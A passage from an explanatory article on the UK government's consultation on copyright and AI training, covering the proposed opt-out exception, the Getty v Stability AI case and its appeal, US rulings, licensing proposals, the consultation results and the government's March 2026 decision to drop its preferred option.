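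The Startup Coalition went further, predicting in its consultation response that developers would go on training their models on British material even if the owners had opted out, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit. On this argument, authors would go unpaid either way, so Britain might as well have the jobs. This assumes that American courts will go on tolerating unlicensed training, which is uncertain.

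Few of these supporters were enthusiastic about Option 3, the opt-out exception. techUK said some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. Google backed a modified version and a separate exception for research. Adobe thought developers would find a broad exception more attractive but said the government also had to address creators' concerns.

### Is unlicensed training already unlawful?

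Pullman told the BBC that the practice was legal, while the Society of Authors said there was "no question" that it was unlawful in the UK. Its legality depends heavily on where the copying happens. Ministers largely agreed with the society about copying done in Britain, but no British court has yet ruled on AI training done in the country, and the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the question "entirely open".

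The limits of the existing exceptions are somewhat unclear. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the UK government that the exception for non-commercial research could be read as permitting some AI training, though it did not cover the whole life of a model. The journal publisher RELX worried that somebody might train a model under that exception and then sell it. A company that copied novels onto a British server for a product that was commercial from the start would have a much weaker claim to an exception.

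*Getty Images v Stability AI* might have settled the matter. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that Getty withdrew that part of its case during the trial for lack of evidence. A lawyer quoted by Complete Music Update blamed "jurisdictional hurdles", because much of the training took place in the United States.

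Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement. Under the 1988 Act, it is unlawful to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if you know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad, such as a pirated paperback, can count if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the same rule applied to Stable Diffusion.

In November 2025 the High Court accepted that a trained model could in principle be an "article", even if it was trained abroad. But it found that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, according to Sidley Austin's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Using infringing copies to make something did not make the result an infringing copy. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that companies training models outside the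 UK "face little legal threat inside it".

Getty then got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that the model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. The wording of the Act gives this argument some support, since the test concerns how an article was made, and making the model involved copying photographs. The judge who granted permission said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, as Tobitt noted. Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

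If Getty wins, a company that trains a model on unlicensed works abroad and then brings it into Britain could infringe British copyright. That would achieve much of what Baroness Kidron wanted from her first amendment, without new legislation. If Getty loses, a British novelist will usually have to rely on American law or prove that a particular model has memorised her book. Some questions will stay open either way, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain infringes, because Getty dropped that claim.

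American law has meanwhile become less favourable to AI developers. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in favour of Thomson Reuters, rejecting an AI company's defence that copying protected works for its training data was fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). One appeals court does not decide the matter for the whole country, and judges assess fair use case by case, but the ruling makes it harder to assume that a developer can avoid copyright problems by training in California.

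### Opting out when a pirate has the book

Suppose a publisher reserves the rights in a novel's e-book, and a pirate then posts the full text on a foreign website. Option 3 covered only works to which the developer had lawful access, and many rights holders thought this clearly excluded pirated material. On that view, the developer should not use the file, whether or not anyone has opted out.

In practice the opt-out would do little to stop the copying. The pirate may have removed the publisher's reservation, and also controls the website's robots.txt file. The text can then reach a developer in a dataset that may not show where each item came from. The author still has a legal claim if the copying happens in Britain, but she has to find out about it first.

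Rights holders wanted a reservation to cover every copy of a work. The Alliance for IP, which represents them, told the UK government that it should apply "irrespective of when, where and how" somebody might copy the work. Developers would then have to check their data against a register. That seems feasible for a complete novel, because software can match long passages of text, but it would be harder for translations or cropped photographs. AI companies preferred signals that a crawler can read automatically where it collects the data.

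They also disagreed about timing. OpenAI feared that if owners could opt out at any point, "each new training run would require ongoing legal reviews", followed by removal and retraining. This is a fair objection to late opt-outs, since a developer can't easily remove one novel from a trained model, but it doesn't justify ignoring a reservation made before the copying. Many authors, however, would be late through no fault of their own, because developers had scraped their books years before anybody proposed the scheme. Alina Trapova of University College London pointed out that legislators would have to decide whether an opt-out could take effect after the mining had happened.

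Even a good technical system would have left the government with a problem. Officials said that if opting out were easy and popular, developers would lose access to many of the most valuable works and would need licences for them, much as they do now. If it were difficult, they said, most works would stay available, especially those of individuals and small firms, and owners trying to sell licences would be "competing with free".

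Several AI developers opposed Option 3 because they expected too many owners to opt out, and many creators opposed it because they feared too few would. Officials had no reliable way to predict the number. The exception would still have helped developers use old forum posts and abandoned websites, whose owners are hard to find and may not care. But an opt-out that properly protected working authors would have given developers very little access to recent novels.

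### Would an exception bring growth?

The largest figures in the economic debate come from an OECD estimate that adopting AI across the economy could add the equivalent of £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK's annual output in 2030. The UK government cited the estimate in its March 2026 impact assessment, and officials called the figures "highly uncertain". They are also a poor guide to the value of an exception, because a British accountancy firm can use a model trained in California without any change to British copyright law. Under the existing rules, the share of British firms using AI rose from 16% to 25% in the year to January 2026. It might have risen faster under looser rules, but nobody has shown that it would have.

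Campaigners also pointed out that the creative industries produced £146 billion in 2024, compared with about £12 billion for the AI sector. However, £62 billion of that came from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Without it, the creative industries produced about £84 billion, still seven times the AI sector's figure. These totals show the size of each sector, but they are little help in estimating what would change if Parliament altered the law.

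Officials declined to put a monetary value on any of the four options. They thought a broad exception would help AI companies most but might discourage investment in creative work. Option 3 would make Britain more attractive to developers than it is now, but less than a broad exception would. They repeated their warning that requiring licences for models trained abroad might keep some of the best ones out of Britain. That would hurt AI companies and also the many British businesses that build their own products on those models.

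It was doubtful whether Option 3 would change where developers trained AI models. The UK government wrote that an exception "may not be decisive", noting that developers also consider energy prices, computing facilities and support for small firms, and that they could continue to train under American or European law after Britain changed its own. Small companies that could not afford to train overseas had the most to gain from an exception.

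Industry groups were more confident. The IP Federation, which represents companies across industries, wanted Option 3 "without delay" to secure investment. UK Music forecast that millions of pounds in potential licensing revenue would be lost. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing. All three represent members with money at stake. The licensing figure suggests that developers could pay more, but it does not show what a novel is worth to them.

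The evidence that a licensing market can exist is better. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were in active talks. Some small publishers therefore do negotiate with AI companies, though the figure combines completed deals with discussions and doesn't show how much money reached authors.

### Payment without consent

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over pirated books. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, a federal judge had found that the company stored more than seven million of them. The same judge had ruled in 2025 that training on books could be fair use. The settlement therefore compensated for piracy and did not establish that a company must pay to train on books it has bought.

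Pullman has said that developers could use his work if they paid for it. The settlement shows that a leading AI company can afford to pay authors a great deal, and that a lawsuit can force it to. But the company had already copied the books, so authors had no chance to refuse. Those who think an author should be able to keep a novel out of a model would not consider later payment an adequate substitute.

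In a working paper of December 2025, described by the UK government, Indian officials proposed a compulsory licence covering all works to which developers had lawful access. Developers would pay a government agency, which would pass the money to the societies that distribute royalties. A novelist would receive a share but could not refuse to let their work be used.

The case for such a scheme is that bargaining individually over billions of works would be very expensive, and might cost more than most of the works would earn. Even the Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers and artists, expected individual payments under licensing deals to be very small. UK Music objected on principle that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Consent also matters financially, because an author who cannot refuse must accept whatever price somebody else sets. A collective licence that authors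 choose to join would preserve the right to refuse while avoiding most individual negotiations.

### The consultation results

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and the rest by email. Option 1, which would require licences in all cases, received 81% of the stated preferences, while 10% were for leaving the law unchanged and only 3% were for Option 3. An earlier progress update put support for Option 1 at 88%, but that figure covered only the online responses. Many people who chose Option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted transparency rules to help them enforce it.

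These percentages do not measure public opinion or the share of writers who opposed the exception. People chose whether to respond, creative organisations encouraged their members to do so, and many respondents sent template answers, which officials counted separately. People who might benefit from a better cancer-screening tool had little reason to answer 47 questions on copyright.

The totals show that a large, organised group strongly rejected Option 3. The written answers were more useful to ministers because they revealed how weak support was among the companies the exception was meant to help. Option 3 was intended as a compromise, but most creators strongly opposed it and several developers wanted something else.

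### What the government did next

On 18 March 2026, eight days after authors handed out *Don't Steal This Book*, ministers announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but they did not choose another option. They said that they needed better evidence, and that they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the changes would work for both the economy and creators. They also wanted to see how courts in the United States and the European Union ruled, and promised to consider the findings of an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.

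Authors thus kept the rights they already had but gained little help in using them. The UK government proposed to work with industry on "best practice" for disclosing training data, and left open whether it would ever legislate. It would not intervene in the licensing market for now, or extend British copyright law to models trained abroad. It did not rule out a different exception in future. Its most definite proposal for changing copyright, on a separate subject, was to remove the protection that British law gives to works generated by a computer without a human author.

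The government's position had barely changed by the summer. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan, called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had used, and more than 10,000 people signed it. The government replied on 27 August that it was considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. It repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable.

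The reply came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, one of several departments with an interest in the subject after a government reorganisation. Narayan (2026) wrote to MPs from the Cabinet Office in September as minister for AI. Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows that Lisa Nandy was still culture secretary in November, with "digital" added to her title. Andy Burnham was prime minister by then, and he published his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) on 30 November.

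On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee that scrutinises Nandy's department, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask who was now in charge of AI and copyright. She said the March announcement had relieved many people in the creative industries, but the government had yet to say what regulation it planned. She asked when it would launch a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face), which it had scheduled for the summer, and when it would publish the review of creators' control over their work. She wanted answers by 30 October.
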